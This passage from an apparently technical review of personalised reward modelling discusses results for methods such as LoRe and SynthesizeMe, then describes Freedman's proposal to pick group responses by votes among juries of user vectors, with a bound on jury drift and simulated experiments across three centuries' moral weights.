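| GPO | 26.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| SynthesizeMe | 19.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

SynthesizeMe's choices were close to random, so even LoRe gained more than five points on Amazon by selecting well. The gain came from the shared part of each model, which had learned what a typical user's text looks like, rather than from information about the individual user. When Ma and colleagues gave each user somebody else's fitted parameters or examples, no trained method's score changed by more than 0.08 points. Similarly, the population direction accounted for all of RBD's improvement on Community Alignment.

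Their explanation is that the profile in the prompt has already personalised all 64 candidates, which leaves little for a user vector to add. The experiment doesn't show how much a vector would help if the language model knew nothing about the user. Nobody asked the users which candidate explanation they liked, either. The labels and the score both measure overlap with the user's own words, which favours a ranker trained to predict that overlap.

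The experiment shows a way to reduce the compute needed for best-of-N. Scoring the candidates with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about as much compute as generating them. A final-layer method can avoid running the separate model if it uses the features that the language model computed while generating the candidates.

### Juries of user vectors

Some decisions need one response for a whole group, such as an online community's moderation policy. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes choosing that response by a vote among user vectors. The method learns V and the first user vectors as LoRe does, but allows negative weights. For each decision, a language model writes a set of candidate responses, and a jury of user vectors ranks them. All jurors rank the same candidates, and the reward is linear, so each candidate's component scores can be computed once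 and reused for every juror. With 30 jurors, 10 candidates and K = 6, computing every juror's scores from these component scores takes 1,800 multiplications.

A voting rule then combines the rankings. Averaging the jurors' rewards instead would be the same as using a single head with their average vector. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place rankings. Language models tend to write near-duplicates, and under this rule an extra copy of a candidate doesn't split its support.

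The jury is also meant to change as a society's values do. At intervals, new participants answer a small subset of the original questions. With V frozen, the program fits each person's vector by penalised logistic regression, adds it to the pool, and discards jurors recruited ω or more rounds ago. Freedman bounds the distance between the jury and the current population, where distance means how far the vectors, scaled to length one, would have to move on average to turn one group into the other:

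distance ≤ average error of the fitted vectors + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

Here δ is the most the population can move in one round. If jurors serve for five rounds and δ is 0.05, outdated jurors add at most 0.1. A shorter window reduces this term but leaves fewer jurors, which increases the sampling error. With several dimensions, that error falls slowly as jurors are added. At K = 6, halving its upper bound takes roughly 32 times as many jurors.

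The bound measures differences between people only along the directions in V. If a society starts to care about something outside those directions, the bound can stay small even though the jury doesn't reflect the change. Updating only the user vectors takes little compute because it assumes that this won't happen.

Instead of learning the directions, Freedman's experiments used six columns of V that stood for moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the responses, and separate instances of it rated each one on the six concerns. Freedman specified by hand how strongly people in the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries weight each concern, and drew simulated annotators from those distributions. Each annotator made 20 noisy comparisons. The fitted vectors ordered 86 to 91 per cent of pairs of new responses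 the same way as the annotators' true vectors.

Juries of 30 then voted on women's rights, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. The rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all jurors came from one century, and in one of three when the jury mixed the three centuries. When the mixed jury voted on women's rights, the most frequent winner under plurality and instant-runoff voting was a response that opposed equal rights on religious grounds. Under Borda count and Copeland's method, which favours the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, it was a response that supported giving the vote to women who had done war work.

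Freedman acknowledges that the winners chosen by single-century juries largely follow from the hand-set weights. The disagreement between voting rules is more instructive, because every rule received ballots from the same simulated population. Even if the vectors describe people accurately, someone still has to choose a rule for counting their votes.
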